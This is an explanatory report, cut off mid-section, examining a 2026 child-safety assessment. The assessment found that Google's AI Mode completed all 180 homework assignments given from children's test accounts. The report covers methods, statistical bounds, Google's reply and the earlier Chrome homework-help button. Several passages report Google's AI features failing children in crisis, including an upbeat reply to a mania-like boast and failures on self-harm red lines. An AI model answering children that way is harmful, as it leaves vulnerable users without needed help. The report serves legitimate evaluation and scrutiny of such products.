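# Homework completion by Google's AI Search: the July 2026 Common Sense Media finding

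## What are AI Overviews and AI Mode, and who rated them?

In July 2026 the Youth AI Safety Institute, which tests AI products for risks to children, published results for AI Mode, the chatbot inside Google Search. Its testers gave AI Mode 180 school assignments from children's accounts and reported that it returned a "complete, submittable response" every time.

The Institute belongs to Common Sense Media, a US nonprofit that reviews media and technology for families. It published the homework finding in Common Sense Media's *Google Search* (2026), a risk assessment dated July 14 and released the next day. Most of the assessment concerns other dangers, such as missed signs of suicidal thinking. It gives Google's AI Search features the Institute's worst rating.

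### How the two features work

Google Search has two features that write answers, AI Overviews and AI Mode. AI Overviews are summaries that Google began placing above the ordinary results in 2024. They appear without the user asking for them. Robby Stein, Google's vice president of product for Search, told The Verge in May 2026 that people will "reliably" see one if they type a question in natural language.

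AI Mode is a chatbot, much like ChatGPT. A student can type a request and then ask for changes to the reply. AI Mode keeps track of what came earlier in the session, whereas an AI Overview starts fresh with every search. It also accepts photos and documents. By May 2026, AI Mode had more than a billion users a month and ran on Gemini 3.5 Flash, one of Google's language models, according to 9to5Google's *Google gets 'intelligent' Search box redesign, information agents, mini apps, & more*.

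Students can open AI Mode by clicking on it, but they can also reach it from a regular search. In May 2026 Google added an "Ask Anything" box at the bottom of every AI Overview, and whatever a student types there continues as a conversation in AI Mode. Attaching a photo or file to a search also opens AI Mode automatically. Stein called the combination "one seamless AI Search experience" in a post reproduced by the Japanese technology site gihyo.jp (2026). This matters for homework because a student can start by looking up the causes of the First World War and end with a five-paragraph essay on them without ever deciding to open a chatbot.

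Suppose a seventh grader has a sheet of geometry problems. The student opens Google on a phone, taps the plus sign in the search box, chooses the camera and photographs the sheet, perhaps adding "answers please". Because the search includes an image, Google opens AI Mode, which reads the problems from the photo, solves them and returns the answers. In one example that the Institute published, AI Mode put all the answers in a table, then offered to explain any problem in full, "like the formulas for the triangles in Problems 8 and 9".

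Google may also keep a photo of the homework after the assignment is done. In June 2026 it told parents that it saves images and files uploaded to Search and uses them to improve its services, including its AI models. Families can turn this setting off, but it is on by default for anyone who already let Google record their web and app activity.

Both features use retrieval-augmented generation to write their answers. A language model is a program trained on an enormous amount of text to continue any text it is given, and on its own it can draw only on that training. In retrieval-augmented generation, the system first runs a search and gives the model passages from the pages it finds, along with the student's question. The model writes one answer from this material, and the system adds links to the pages.

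The web version of Common Sense Media's *Google Search* explains that those links generally lead to pages the system consulted. But the model compresses and rewords what it retrieved and mixes in material from its training, so a page may not support the sentence beside its link. How much retrieval contributes presumably also depends on the assignment. Thousands of pages discuss the causes of the First World War, but there is probably no page for a teacher's own worksheet, so the model has to do those problems itself.

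Google uses the name "Gemini" for both the language models that power AI Mode and a separate product, the Gemini app, which is a stand-alone chatbot that a student has to open on purpose. A child who wants help with triangles might see little difference between the app and AI Mode, but Google places more controls on the app. Parents must enable it for a child under 13, and Google applies different model policies to under-13s and to teenagers. Parents and schools can also block it.

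Even when Google widened access to Gemini in August 2026, by opening a Gemini tab to students of all ages in Google Classroom, its platform for schoolwork, the tab stayed off wherever a district had already switched Gemini off, as Education Week (2026) reported. Search offered no such choice when the Institute tested it. In November 2026 Google announced that schools could have Search with its AI features or no Search at all, according to Merod (2026), in *How are schools responding to Google's AI Search controversy?*

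### Why they reach children

Google handles an estimated 14 billion searches a day. Its search engine is the default on many devices children use, including Chromebooks, the laptops running Google's operating system that many American schools hand out. Children also use it on their phones and in libraries. Google Search is the same for everyone under 18, with no separate age limit on the AI features, so a nine-year-old gets the same AI Mode as a high school senior. The Institute tested Search from accounts for an 11-year-old and a 15-year-old and found no meaningful difference in how it behaved.

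Google has some protections for minors. The main one is SafeSearch, a filter that removes mainly explicit material such as pornography and is on by default for signed-in users under 18. It was active on all the test accounts, but there was little reason to expect it to block a page of solved equations. Google also withholds a few experimental features from younger users and reminds teenagers more often that AI answers can be wrong.

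Family Link is Google's parental-control service. It lets parents manage a child's settings and see the child's activity, though from age 13 a teenager can choose whether to accept that supervision. The Institute managed all its test accounts through Family Link. Schools issue their own accounts, which the school's IT administrators manage, according to Google's guide to AI in education. The Institute did not test school accounts, so it infers its claims about school laptops from how Search was built and what its family accounts could do.

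Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026) is the source of the 75% figure cited in most accounts of the assessment. The polling firm SSRS surveyed 1,204 American children aged 9 to 17 in March 2026, and that share had used or interacted with AI summaries in search results. Fewer had used chatbots (67%) or any other kind of AI in the survey. Even among 9- to 12-year-olds, 67% had used or interacted with the summaries.

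The July assessment says that 75% of teens and tweens "now use" AI answers in search, which is a little stronger than what the survey measured. The survey asked whether children had ever used an AI summary on any search engine. The homework finding is about AI Mode, for which the survey gives no separate figure. When Common Sense Media asked children which AI they used most, 40% named ChatGPT and 24% named a Google product. The 75% figure is good evidence that AI answers in search are a normal part of childhood in the United States, but it doesn't measure how many children photograph their worksheets for AI to complete.

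Among the children who used AI, 44% used it on a school computer or tablet and 78% on their own device.

### The Institute and its funders

Common Sense Media launched the Youth AI Safety Institute on May 5, 2026, two weeks before the testing of Google Search began. The Institute's approach is modeled on car crash tests. As an outside body, it tests the products children use most and publishes the scores, in the hope that manufacturers will improve those products. Robbie Torney, Common Sense Media's head of AI and digital assessments, leads the evaluations. The Institute started with an annual budget of $20 million, according to a CNN story carried by the Colorado television station KRDO.

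Some of that money comes from Google's competitors. Common Sense Media lists Anthropic, the OpenAI Foundation and Pinterest as the Institute's industry-related funders, alongside philanthropies such as the Walton Family Foundation and the Bezos Family Foundation. Anthropic makes the chatbot Claude, and the OpenAI Foundation is the nonprofit behind the maker of ChatGPT, the product that children in the survey named most often. In January 2026, Common Sense Media and OpenAI also announced joint support for a California ballot measure on children's safety with AI. According to Axios' *Google's AI search fails child-safety tests*, Google has had various partnerships with Common Sense Media but does not currently fund the Institute.

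The Institute says it is solely responsible for its standards and evaluations and keeps "complete editorial independence" over what it publishes. Its conflict-of-interest policy bars current employees and affiliates of funders from its board of advisors. One advisor, John Giannandrea, used to run search and AI at Google.

Common Sense Media's ratings are a better guide to its independence than its own statement. It has rated ChatGPT "high risk" and Claude "moderate risk", according to Tech Policy Press' *Unpacking the Goals of Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute*. It also rated the version of Gemini for schools "high risk" and Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, "unacceptable risk". ChatGPT got its poor rating even though Common Sense Media has taken money from OpenAI. A skeptic could still point out that Claude was rated less risky than Gemini, and these ratings can't settle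 whether it deserved to be.

Funding could also influence which products the Institute examines first, even if it doesn't affect the scores. But Google Search would be near the top of any sensible list because so many children use it. Funding is also less of a concern for the homework finding than for most others, because people can check it with little more than a child's account and some worksheets.

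### Where homework sits in the rating

The Institute rates risk on a five-step scale: Minimal, Low, Moderate, High and Unacceptable. It applies the scale to eight "AI Principles", its standards for how AI should behave with children. Google's AI Search features scored High or Unacceptable on seven of them.

| Principle | What the Institute looks at | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Keep Kids & Teens Safe | Protection of children's health and safety, including the "Red Lines" | Unacceptable |
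| Be Effective | Whether the product works and brings a real benefit | High |
| Prioritize Fairness | Bias, and whether all children share the benefits | High |
| Put People First | Children's rights and agency, and whether adults stay involved | Unacceptable |
| Support Human Connection | Relationships with people as against dependence on AI | High |
| Be Trustworthy | Sound evidence and resistance to misinformation | High |
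| Use Data Responsibly | Handling of personal and sensitive data | Moderate |
| Be Transparent & Accountable | Openness, feedback tools and human oversight | High |

Within the first principle, the Institute tests for what it calls Red Lines, harms that can be extreme and often irreversible for a child. Google's features failed all five: encouraging suicide or self-harm, sexual exploitation (including deepfakes), access to dangerous substances, reinforcing delusions, and disordered eating.

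The Institute counts homework completion under "Put People First", not as a Red Line. The testers object there mainly that AI Mode will do a student's work on a school device and the school has no way to restrict it. Elsewhere in the assessment, they also argue that finished answers cut short the effort through which students learn, a complaint one might expect to fall under "Be Effective".

That principle did receive an Unacceptable rating, but homework was one of three problems behind it. The other two were that nobody could turn the AI features off and that children have to judge for themselves whether a confident-sounding answer is true. The Institute does not rate homework separately or say how much each problem counted toward the rating.

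The failures with children in crisis were enough to make Google Search's overall rating Unacceptable. The Institute does not average the eight ratings, because an average would let good marks in one area cancel out life-threatening failures in another. It considers how severe and how likely each harm is, and rates the whole product Unacceptable if a severe harm occurs with any meaningful frequency. Under these rules, Google Search would have received the same overall rating even if AI Mode had refused all 180 homework assignments.

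The "unacceptable risk" rating is not a verdict on homework, though press coverage made this easy to miss. *Common Sense Media says Google's AI Search poses an "unacceptable risk"* (Constantin, 2026), an article on the technology site The Next Web, lists homework first among the report's findings, under a headline about unacceptable risk to students. Both the finding and the headline are accurate, but any case against AI Mode for completing homework has to rest on the 180 assignments.

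## How was the homework test run, and what does 180 out of 180 show?

Between May 19 and July 1, 2026, the Institute's researchers gave Google's AI Search features 2,624 prompts, following seven test plans. The 180 homework assignments, about 7% of the total, belonged to a plan the Institute named "Academic Integrity". Half were math problem sets and half were humanities essays, according to Common Sense Media.

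Press accounts differ on the dates. *Scathing Analysis Concludes Google Search's AI Tools Are Bad for Kids* (Klein, 2026) says testing ended on June 1. This is probably a mistake, because the same article mentions a wrong answer about the Billboard chart for June 20. *Google's AI Search is failing kids* (Fowler, 2026), the Institute's own article on the results, says testing lasted six weeks, which fits an end date of July 1.

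### The accounts and the requests

A parent account actively supervised the 11-year-old's test account but not the 15-year-old's, and both had SafeSearch on. "We tested the safest version of search available," Torney told Klein, adding that students who aren't logged in might get different results. This was a sensible choice for testing homework, because any limit Google had put on doing schoolwork for children should have shown up on an account with a child's age on it.

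The children's accounts also lacked some features that adults get. According to its help page for AI Mode, Google restricts the stronger "Pro" model to people with a personal account that they manage on their own, so the 11-year-old's account presumably finished the assignments with the standard model.

All the accounts were based in the San Francisco Bay Area, which affected some results. Searches about health, for example, brought up nearby hospitals. The Institute warns that people elsewhere may see different results. That caution is reasonable for hospital searches, but location seems unlikely to affect whether AI Mode solves a sheet of equations.

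Google also flagged and removed many of the test accounts during testing. The Institute says the accounts had violated Google's content policy, so prompts about drugs or deepfakes probably triggered the removals, rather than homework questions. It doesn't say whether the removals interrupted any homework tests or how many accounts it used in total.

The testers posed as children who wanted the AI to do an assignment for them. Torney told Klein that AI Mode was "very happy to do our homework for us". It never suggested working on the problems together, though Google's other Gemini products sometimes do. Asking outright was the right way to test whether Google had built in any resistance, but it shows much less about what happens when a student asks for a hint.

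It is unclear how testers entered the homework into Search. The assessment describes "uploaded assignments", while Fowler describes a child who pastes homework into the search box. The difference could matter because attaching a file opens AI Mode and typing a search normally doesn't. But Google lists copy and paste as one way to upload an image or PDF, so both descriptions may refer to the same method. Fowler also writes that Search "launched into AI Mode" when testers asked it to do their homework, as it would with an attachment.

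### What counted as finished

An attempt counted as a success only if AI Mode gave a "complete, submittable response". This probably means finished work that a student could hand in unchanged, but the Institute doesn't define the phrase further.

In the one published example, a sheet of geometry problems, AI Mode gave every answer in a table and offered to explain the steps. A student who wanted to learn could have accepted the offer, but the answers were enough to finish the sheet without it.

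The example also shows that the criterion leaves room for judgment. A table of answers is ready to hand in if the teacher only wants answers. Many math teachers want to see the work, and for them the table would be incomplete until the student asked for it in another message. That extra step would hardly slow down a student determined to copy, but a strict scorer might still have marked the response as partial. The Institute doesn't say how its scorers handled such cases.

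Essays are harder to judge because one can reach the required length and still skip half of the question. The Institute also found that AI Mode does not adapt its vocabulary to the user's age, so an essay written for the 11-year-old could be complete but not sound like the child's own writing.

The assessment gives the homework result as a single percentage, but it includes more detail about scoring in other sections. For children in crisis, the Institute selected 214 prompts per feature that called for a hotline or medical referral, set a pass mark of 95%, and explained in a footnote why it chose that number. It rated answers about history as "adequate" if they contained most of the expected elements and none of the Institute's warning signs. For bias, it used a five-point scale.

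### What the Institute did not publish

Apart from the one example, the 40-page assessment doesn't include the assignments or what the testers typed with them. It doesn't give grade levels either, so the math could have been fifth-grade fractions, precalculus or a mixture. *Google's AI search features pose 'unacceptable risk' to children, new report finds* (Grabenstein, 2026) calls the assignments "hypothetical", which suggests they didn't come from real classrooms, but the Institute doesn't say where they came from.

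The Institute also doesn't provide a scoring rubric or say who did the scoring. The person who posed as the child may also have decided whether the response could be submitted, with nobody checking. Nor does the Institute say whether AI Mode always finished the work in its first reply. The test plans as a whole included both single searches and longer conversations, and a response that took three rounds of requests would be weaker evidence that AI Mode readily does homework than an immediate one. Torney's remark about the lack of pushback suggests that testers didn't need to press for an answer.

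The Institute released no transcripts or other raw data and didn't break down the homework results by account, so other people can run a similar test but can't repeat this one.

These gaps would matter more if the result had been 70%, because that figure would depend on which responses the scorers had counted as failures. At 100%, the worry is that the criterion was so loose that nearly anything would pass. But even a loose criterion should have excluded a refusal, a set of hints or a page of links. Google says that AI Mode sometimes shows links when it lacks confidence in an AI answer, and the Institute's testers saw this happen with some sensitive prompts. They reported no such case with homework. The best-supported part of the finding is therefore that AI Mode never declined an assignment, while the quality of the finished work is less certain.

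### Counting the assignments

The 180 assignments may not all have been different. Under its table of the seven test plans, Common Sense Media notes that the figures are "cumulative sums across features (AI Overview, AI Mode) and test accounts". If a tester tried the same essay prompt from both the 11-year-old's and the 15-year-old's account, it would count twice, or four times if the tester used both features on each account.

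The Institute counts other results in the assessment the same way. For instance, it describes 30 substance-use prompts per feature that called for a referral, then reports on 60 searches across both features.

The homework finding doesn't fit the note as well, because it lists all 180 completions under AI Mode alone. If half of the attempts had gone to AI Overviews, AI Mode could have completed at most 90. The automatic switch may explain this. A tester who attached a worksheet to an ordinary search would have ended up in AI Mode, so attempts that began in different places could all have finished there. Or the testers may have used only AI Mode for homework, in which case the 180 would combine results across accounts but not across features. In *What to know about Google turning on Gemini for schools* (August 2026), Torney attributes the 180 to "these AI search features" together, which doesn't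 show which explanation is right.

The testers may also have repeated assignments on the same account. The Institute says it often runs a prompt, or variants of it, several times because AI models' responses can vary. In its history testing, 36 queries concerned Rosalind Franklin's part in the discovery of DNA. It is therefore safest to read 180 as the number of attempts. The testers may have used 180 different worksheets and essay prompts, or 90, or far fewer.

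### How much the repeats matter

Repeating an assignment adds less information than testing a new one. If AI Mode completes a fractions worksheet for the 11-year-old, it will almost certainly complete the same worksheet for the 15-year-old.

A short calculation shows the size of the effect. Suppose AI Mode completes some fraction *p* of all assignments like the ones in the test. If the attempts are independent, meaning that the result of one says nothing about the next, then the chance of *n* completions in a row is *p* multiplied by itself *n* times, or *pⁿ*. The 95% lower bound is the value of *p* at which a perfect run would happen only 5% of the time:

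*pⁿ* = 0.05, so *p* = 0.05^(1/*n*)

With 180 independent attempts, the bound is about 98.3%. If AI Mode's true completion rate on such assignments were below 98.3%, it would complete all 180 less than one time in twenty.

Now suppose testers ran each of 45 assignments four times, and all four runs of an assignment always had the same outcome. The three extra runs would add no information, so *n* would be 45 and the bound would fall to about 93.6%.

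The figure of 45 is only an illustration, since the Institute hasn't published the number of distinct assignments. It comes from dividing 180 by four, assuming every assignment was run on two accounts and two features. Because 45 is odd, it can't be exactly right if the assignments were split evenly between subjects. The table shows how the bound changes under other assumptions, always treating repeat runs as adding no evidence.

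| Different assignments | Runs of each | 95% lower bound on completion rate |
|---|---|---|
| 180 | 1 | 98.3% |
| 90 | 2 | 96.7% |
| 45 | 4 | 93.6% |
| 10 | 18 | 74.1% |

The repeats probably added some information. When the Institute's testers repeated identical history questions, 43% of the repeated queries returned materially different answers. But whether AI Mode finishes an assignment presumably varies less than what it writes. For a given number of assignments, the best estimate of the bound is therefore between that row of the table and the top one.

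The bounds are also lower for each subject alone. For essays, the bound would be 96.7% if all 90 were independent, and roughly 87% if there were about 22 different prompts, as in the illustration.

For most purposes, the difference between 98.3% and 93.6% isn't important. A student who knows that AI Mode will do 15 out of 16 worksheets has about as much reason to try it as one who knows it will do 59 out of 60. Both figures also rule out a working safeguard that the testers happened to miss. If AI Mode had redirected even one homework request in ten, it would have had less than a 1% chance of completing all of 45 different assignments. The evidence would start to look weak only if the testers relied on a handful of assignments.

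A more serious limitation is that the formula is valid only for a random sample, and the testers chose which assignments to include. They tried math problem sets and humanities essays but, as far as the published description shows, no lab reports, programming exercises, translations or drawings, so neither 98.3% nor 93.6% applies to these. AI Mode might translate a French paragraph as readily as it solves an equation, but a lab report needs measurements that the student took in class, and AI Mode could only make them up.

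The same applies to unusual assignments within the two subjects. A typed worksheet is easier for a computer to read than a blurry photo of a teacher's handwriting. An essay question that asks students to build on Tuesday's class discussion depends on information AI Mode doesn't have. It might still produce a confident-sounding essay, and a scorer who wasn't in the class could well count it as submittable.

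### What the test left unmeasured

The test measured whether AI Mode would finish schoolwork when someone using a child's account asked it to. In the heading above the finding, Common Sense Media goes further, claiming that AI Mode completes "every homework assignment it is given" and is "compromising how kids learn". The first claim generalizes from 180 attempts to all homework. The second is about learning, which the test didn't measure, since no students took part. Below the heading, Common Sense Media writes more cautiously that AI Mode "can short-circuit" the effort through which students learn, an argument based on research on learning rather than on the 180 attempts.

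The finding also doesn't measure correctness. The Institute doesn't report how many of the math answers were right or what grade a teacher would have given the essays. A problem set with three wrong answers could still be complete and submittable. The assessment's accuracy results come from questions about history and current events.

Adult testers made all the requests, so the 180 completions also don't show how often children ask for finished homework or what they do with it. Some children may copy the table of answers onto the worksheet. Others may solve the problems first and upload the sheet to check their work, and AI Mode would probably give them the same table.

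The Institute reported no results for other products on the same assignments, so we can't say that AI Mode is more likely to do homework than ChatGPT or any other chatbot. The contrast with Google's other products is also uncertain. Torney told Klein that those products sometimes push back, but in August Torney wrote that the version of Gemini for schools, which the Institute had tested separately in January, would also write full essays and complete homework when asked. A comparison would require giving each product the same assignments with the same wording.

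The finding also describes AI Search as it was when tested. Google, which disputes the assessment's methods, told the Institute that it had made changes to address some of the prompts. The Institute published without checking those changes, and it is unclear whether any of them affected homework.

### Family accounts and school accounts

The Institute tested only family accounts, so its complaint about school laptops holds only if AI Mode also completes homework for students logged in at school.

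Constantin writes that Google "confirmed that the AI experience is the same for all users". The article credits the technology site Mashable for Google's criticism of the testing, but it gives no quotation or named spokesperson for the statement about accounts. The statement is therefore secondhand, and its exact wording matters because "the AI experience" could mean that AI Mode gives everyone the same responses, or merely that everyone has the same features.

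The article is also slightly wrong to say that Google made AI Mode available to everyone immediately, including education accounts. According to PPC Land's *Google extends AI Mode to Workspace accounts in the US*, American Workspace accounts, which organizations manage, got it in July 2025, after consumer accounts already had it. That was still almost a year before the Institute's test, so the delay doesn't undermine the comparison.

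According to Google's help page on access by age, students under 18 with school accounts can see AI Overviews in some countries but can't use Search Labs, where Google lets people try experimental search features. The page doesn't mention AI Mode, so it leaves unclear whether these students can use it.

Google's help page for AI Mode is a better clue. Google explains there that people can use AI Mode without saving their search history, and mentions Workspace users whose administrator has turned off a service called "Search and Assistant" as people who have no such history. This implies that they can still open AI Mode. But Workspace users include office workers, and Google doesn't say there whether the same is true for a sixth grader.

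*Feature Request*, a post on a Google discussion forum, provides evidence from an actual school. The administrator of a school with child and adult accounts had already blocked the Gemini app and wanted to block AI Mode too, since its button was now on every Google Search page. The administrator reports that Google's support staff confirmed that no control for it existed. This supports the Institute's claim about school devices, but it is one person's account, and the administrator doesn't describe trying AI Mode from a student's login. The administrator and someone who replied both call AI Mode a Search Labs feature, and Google's rules keep under-18s with school accounts out of Search Labs, so it is uncertain what the students at that school could open.

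Some schools turn off the Search and Assistant service. Their students can still use some features, including AI Overviews and Lens, Google's tool for searching with an image, according to Google's *Turn Search and Assistant on or off for users*. Search then works for them much as it does for people who haven't signed in. Torney warned that results might differ in this situation, which the Institute didn't test. Still, without a signal that the user is a child, Search has even less basis for limiting homework help.

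Google's *History and Personalization in Search services for Workspace for Education users* states that Google does not use school accounts' saved Search history, which can include uploaded files, to train generative AI models. For family accounts, Google can use saved uploads to improve those models. This difference affects what happens to a worksheet afterward, not whether AI Mode completes it.

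AI Mode probably would have completed the same assignments for any student whose school account could access it in the summer of 2026. Nothing in Google's documentation suggests a homework restriction for schools, and Google had an obvious reason to mention one in July if it existed. A direct test would be better evidence, and a district administrator with a spare student account could try twenty worksheets in an afternoon.

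The result would need a date, because school accounts started to diverge from family accounts in November 2026. Google announced then that Search would get Guided Learning, which asks students questions step by step instead of giving them the answer (Phillips, 2026, *Designing responsible AI for learning*). Google is starting with a pilot in selected American schools (Rojas, 2026, *Google rolls out Guided Learning AI tool to schools worldwide*). It also plans to turn off AI tools for K–12 students in 2027 unless their school turns them on (McNeal, 2026, *Google is making it harder for schools to say no to AI*). A student in the pilot may already get a different response to a worksheet than the Institute's testers got in June.

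## What did Google reply, and does the reply answer the homework finding?

Google rejected the assessment on the day it came out, but none of its quoted replies mentions homework. The company gave much the same statement to several news outlets. *Google fires back at report claiming Search's AI tools are unsafe* (McNeal, 2026) includes the longest version, along with further points from Google.

In the statement, Google called its AI Search features "an incredibly useful way for kids and teens to learn". It pointed to the protections built into Search and said parents can turn Search off. It criticized the test as "a narrow set of ambiguous and contrived queries" and said people don't search this way in practice. Google also told reporters that it couldn't reproduce many of the responses, and told Klein that its own testing had produced better ones.

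Google saw a draft of the report before publication. Common Sense Media invited the company to correct factual errors and made corrections "where warranted", but gave it no say over findings or ratings. The 180 completions stayed in the published version. The Institute doesn't list the corrections it made, so it's unclear whether Google accepted that number or challenged it without success.

### "Ambiguous and contrived"

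Google's complaint about ambiguity makes most sense for the mental health prompts, which is where Google applied it. Google told Klein that many queries had more than one reading and that assuming a user was in crisis could do harm. In one test, the tester boasted of going three days without sleep, which the Institute intended as a sign of mania, and AI Overviews answered "grindset locked in!" That was a bad reply, but a tired student might well type the same boast during finals week. The Institute maintains that offering help to someone who doesn't need it causes no harm.

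Homework requests don't have this problem. A child who uploads a page of equations and asks for the answers wants the answers.

"Narrow" and "contrived" are fairer descriptions of the homework test. The testers tried only two kinds of assignment, and eWeek's *Google Disputes Child-Safety Report on AI Search as Control Gap Persists* (2026) cautions that the result applies only to the ones they selected. But asking a search engine for homework help is not unusual. Google put a "homework help" button in its Chrome browser in 2025. Five weeks after the assessment, Google's blog post *5 new ways to level up your learning with Search* (Verma, 2026) promoted Search to students as a way to study for classes and standardized tests.

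Google's other points do little to answer the finding:

- **Checking answers.** Google says it gives young users tips on double-checking information. Those might help a student catch a wrong answer, but a student who checks ten copied answers still hasn't solved the ten problems.
- **Confidence.** Google told McNeal that its AI features respond only when the company has confidence in the AI's answer. If so, AI Mode was working as designed when it completed the assignments.
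- **Turning Search off.** Parents can use Family Link to block Google Search on Android devices and in Chrome, as Grabenstein reported. That would keep AI Mode away from the worksheet, but the child would also lose the ordinary search results.

### Did Google try the assignments?

Google's claim that it couldn't reproduce the results would be its strongest reply if it covered homework, but news outlets worded the claim differently. Grabenstein and McNeal both wrote that Google couldn't reproduce or verify "many of the responses" highlighted in the assessment. Axios wrote more broadly that the company couldn't recreate or verify the report's findings, which, taken literally, would include those on the 180 assignments.

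The narrower wording is probably closer to what Google meant, because two outlets reported it independently and "many" is an odd word to drop by accident. None of this coverage includes a direct reply from Google to the homework finding, such as an account of giving AI Mode a worksheet and getting hints or a refusal.

Google couldn't have repeated the homework test exactly from the published assessment, which includes only one example. But its staff could have tried any twenty worksheets of their own, and if AI Mode had turned down even four, Google would have had a simple, quotable rebuttal.

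Random variation in the answers is also a poor explanation for any disagreement about homework. eWeek points out that AI Mode and AI Overviews can answer the same question differently each time, which makes individual failures hard to reproduce. This could explain much of the dispute over crisis prompts. AI Overviews gave suitable help in 58% of the cases that called for it, so Google might rerun a failed prompt and see a good response. With homework, the Institute reported the same outcome all 180 times, so a rerun should nearly always produce it again.

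Google's claim that its own tests gave "higher quality" responses, in Klein's paraphrase, is hard to apply to homework. While a better response to a child in crisis leads the child to get help, a better response to a worksheet could be a more accurate set of answers, which would make copying more attractive. AI Mode would meet the Institute's objection only if it had guided the student through the work, and Google didn't claim that it had.

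Google reported making changes for some prompts, but these are unverified and don't answer the homework finding either. Common Sense Media responds that its findings "are not built on individual prompts". This is a reasonable answer for homework, because adjusting the response to one geometry sheet would not change the response to another.

Google did not dispute the specifics of the homework result, but its silence isn't an admission. The Institute had also accused it of mishandling suicidal children, and any company would answer that accusation first.

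### The "homework help" button in Chrome

Google had faced a dispute about homework less than a year earlier. On September 2, 2025, it released a version of Chrome that showed a "homework help" button in the address bar on some course websites. According to Emory University's *What is Google's "Homework Help"?* (2025), the button was Google Lens, which Chrome relabeled when a signed-in user opened a course in Canvas, a widely used platform for coursework.

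Clicking the Chrome button sent a screenshot of the page to Google, according to Lesley University's *Advisory* to its staff. Lens then read the question on the screen and could answer it with an AI Overview. The Washington Post's *Teachers got mad about a cheat button in Chrome* (2025) describes a student in an online quiz who gets "choice B" as the suggested answer two clicks after the button appears.

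Instructors objected most to where Google had put the button. Ian Linkletter, a librarian at the British Columbia Institute of Technology, accused Google of "shoving AI in students' faces during exams". Others told The Washington Post that students might mistake the button for an approved part of the course. Nobody had consulted the teachers, and they couldn't tell why the button appeared on some pages and not others. Google said only that it could appear when the company's systems determined it might be useful on a site.

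Sage Freeman, an associate dean at Chemeketa Community College in Oregon, also complained about privacy, calling it "irresponsible and unethical" to capture data from a password-protected site. Google replied that it stored the data only temporarily, to process the query, and didn't use it to train AI.

Brandon Cooke, a philosophy professor at Minnesota State University, Mankato, tried the button on his own assessments and got some good answers and some poor ones. The Washington Post found no public reports of students cheating with it, though the school year had barely begun.

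Several days after the newspaper contacted Google, the company said it had temporarily paused the button, but didn't promise to keep it off. Spokesman Craig Ewer said students "value tools that help them learn and understand things visually". D2L, which makes the course platform Brightspace, passed on a message in which Google described the button as a test of a shortcut to Lens. Google said it had paused the test to take in feedback and would "continue to iterate".

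CalMatters (2025) reported that, as of November 2025, Google still had no plans to remove Lens from Chrome, even on school-issued laptops. The company doesn't appear to have announced whether the button will return. By summer 2026, its return hardly mattered because a student could reach AI Mode by attaching a screenshot to any search.

In 2025 Google withdrew the button, but its AI could still answer schoolwork. Google's defense then was much the same as in July 2026, that the tools help students learn. The button was arguably worse than AI Mode, because Google placed it in front of students in the middle of a quiz, whereas students have to bring their assignments to AI Mode. But after the complaints about the button, Google must have known that teachers objected to its AI answering schoolwork.

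### What Google has said since

Google came closest to addressing the finding in November 2026, when it announced changes for schools. *Google promises to stop doing students’ homework for them* (Meltzer, 2026) quotes Kevin McKee, a research scientist at the AI laboratory Google DeepMind, explaining the problem. "By default, we train AI models to be helpful assistants," McKee said, meaning assistants that can do the user's work. But students have to do the work themselves to learn, McKee added.

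This explains the result of 180 out of 180 better than anything in the July statement. Google had trained the model to do what people ask, testers asked it to do homework, and it did. McKee also accepted the main premise of the Institute's complaint, as did Chris Phillips, the head of Google's education business. Phillips said the changes would promote "productive struggle", a phrase the Institute had used in July for the effort that AI Mode cuts short.

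Neither of them was responding to the 180 assignments, though. In a passage Rojas quoted, Phillips credited the new approach to conversations with schools, teachers, researchers and policymakers. The changes also don't closely match what the Institute tested. Google said Guided Learning would replace AI Overviews on school accounts, but the Institute had tested AI Mode on family accounts. A child who photographs a worksheet on a personal phone may therefore see no difference, and the headline on Meltzer's article overstates what Google promised.

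### The best case for Google

Google could have defended AI Mode better than it did. People of all ages use search, and they may submit the same worksheet for different reasons. A parent may want to check a child's fractions, a teacher may need an answer key, and some students have already solved the problems and want to check their answers. AI Mode can't tell from a photograph who intends to copy, and treating everyone as if they did would make it irritating and less useful for everyone else.

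Answers can also help students learn. In the Institute's geometry example, AI Mode offered to write out a "full, multi-step explanation" for any problem, which could help a student who is stuck and has nobody to ask. If AI Mode refused to give answers, a student who only wanted to copy could open another chatbot.

The argument about adults is the weakest part of this case, because Google knew the ages on the test accounts and already uses age to decide who gets SafeSearch by default. Common Sense Media recommends steering the user toward "learning support" when a student account submits something that looks like homework, such as an essay prompt or a problem set with several parts. It doesn't ask Google to stop solving equations for everyone. Google would sometimes mistake an adult for a student, for instance when a parent borrows a child's tablet, but the parent would just be offered an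 explanation instead of an answer key.

The point about explanations is more persuasive, but it is weakened by the fact that AI Mode supplied every answer first and left the explanation as an optional extra. Google draws this distinction in its own marketing. Its *AI and learning* presents Guided Learning in Gemini as a way to "unearth the answer instead of just giving it away". A defender could reply that students choose Guided Learning, and that Search should leave them the same choice. That is reasonable for a 17-year-old preparing for an exam, but much less convincing for the 11-year-old whose account got the same treatment.

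A determined teenager with a phone will find another chatbot. But a school can block other chatbots on its own laptops, whereas removing AI Mode took "challenging technical workarounds", according to Meltzer. The availability of ChatGPT at home isn't much of a reason for Google to offer the same service through a school's search engine.

### Money from Google's rivals

Google doesn't mention the Institute's funding in its quoted statements, but an obvious objection is that some of the money comes from Anthropic and the OpenAI Foundation. Common Sense Media discloses on the first page of the assessment that its funders include makers of some of the technologies it evaluates.

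Common Sense Media has criticized those funders' chatbots, which is somewhat reassuring. Axios pointed, for example, to a March 2026 report in which the group warned that Claude could "confidently state incorrect information".

Bias also seems unlikely to have produced the homework result. Google had the draft, could test its own product and had a strong incentive to find a counterexample, but it hasn't offered one.

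Bias could more easily affect what the Institute chose not to publish. It gave no results for ChatGPT or Claude on the same assignments. If those chatbots had also completed all 180, AI Mode's score would look more typical of chatbots than peculiar to Google. There is no evidence that funding explains the missing comparison, and the Institute's complaint about Google depends more on the lack of an off switch than on how rivals behave. But a school that moved its students to a funder's chatbot after reading the assessment would have no evidence from this test that the new chatbot does less homework.

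## Are the answers good enough to hand in?

The Institute published no marks for the 180 finished assignments, but most would probably have earned a passing grade. This rough estimate is based on the Institute's scores for Google's AI on history, current events and sources, and on outside groups' tests of Google's models on facts and school math. None of this testing involved grading AI Mode's homework directly.

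### History and the news

The history test came closest to schoolwork. Testers entered 278 prompts on subjects such as the Crusades and women in science, and Common Sense Media rated 92% of the answers from the two features "adequate" or better.

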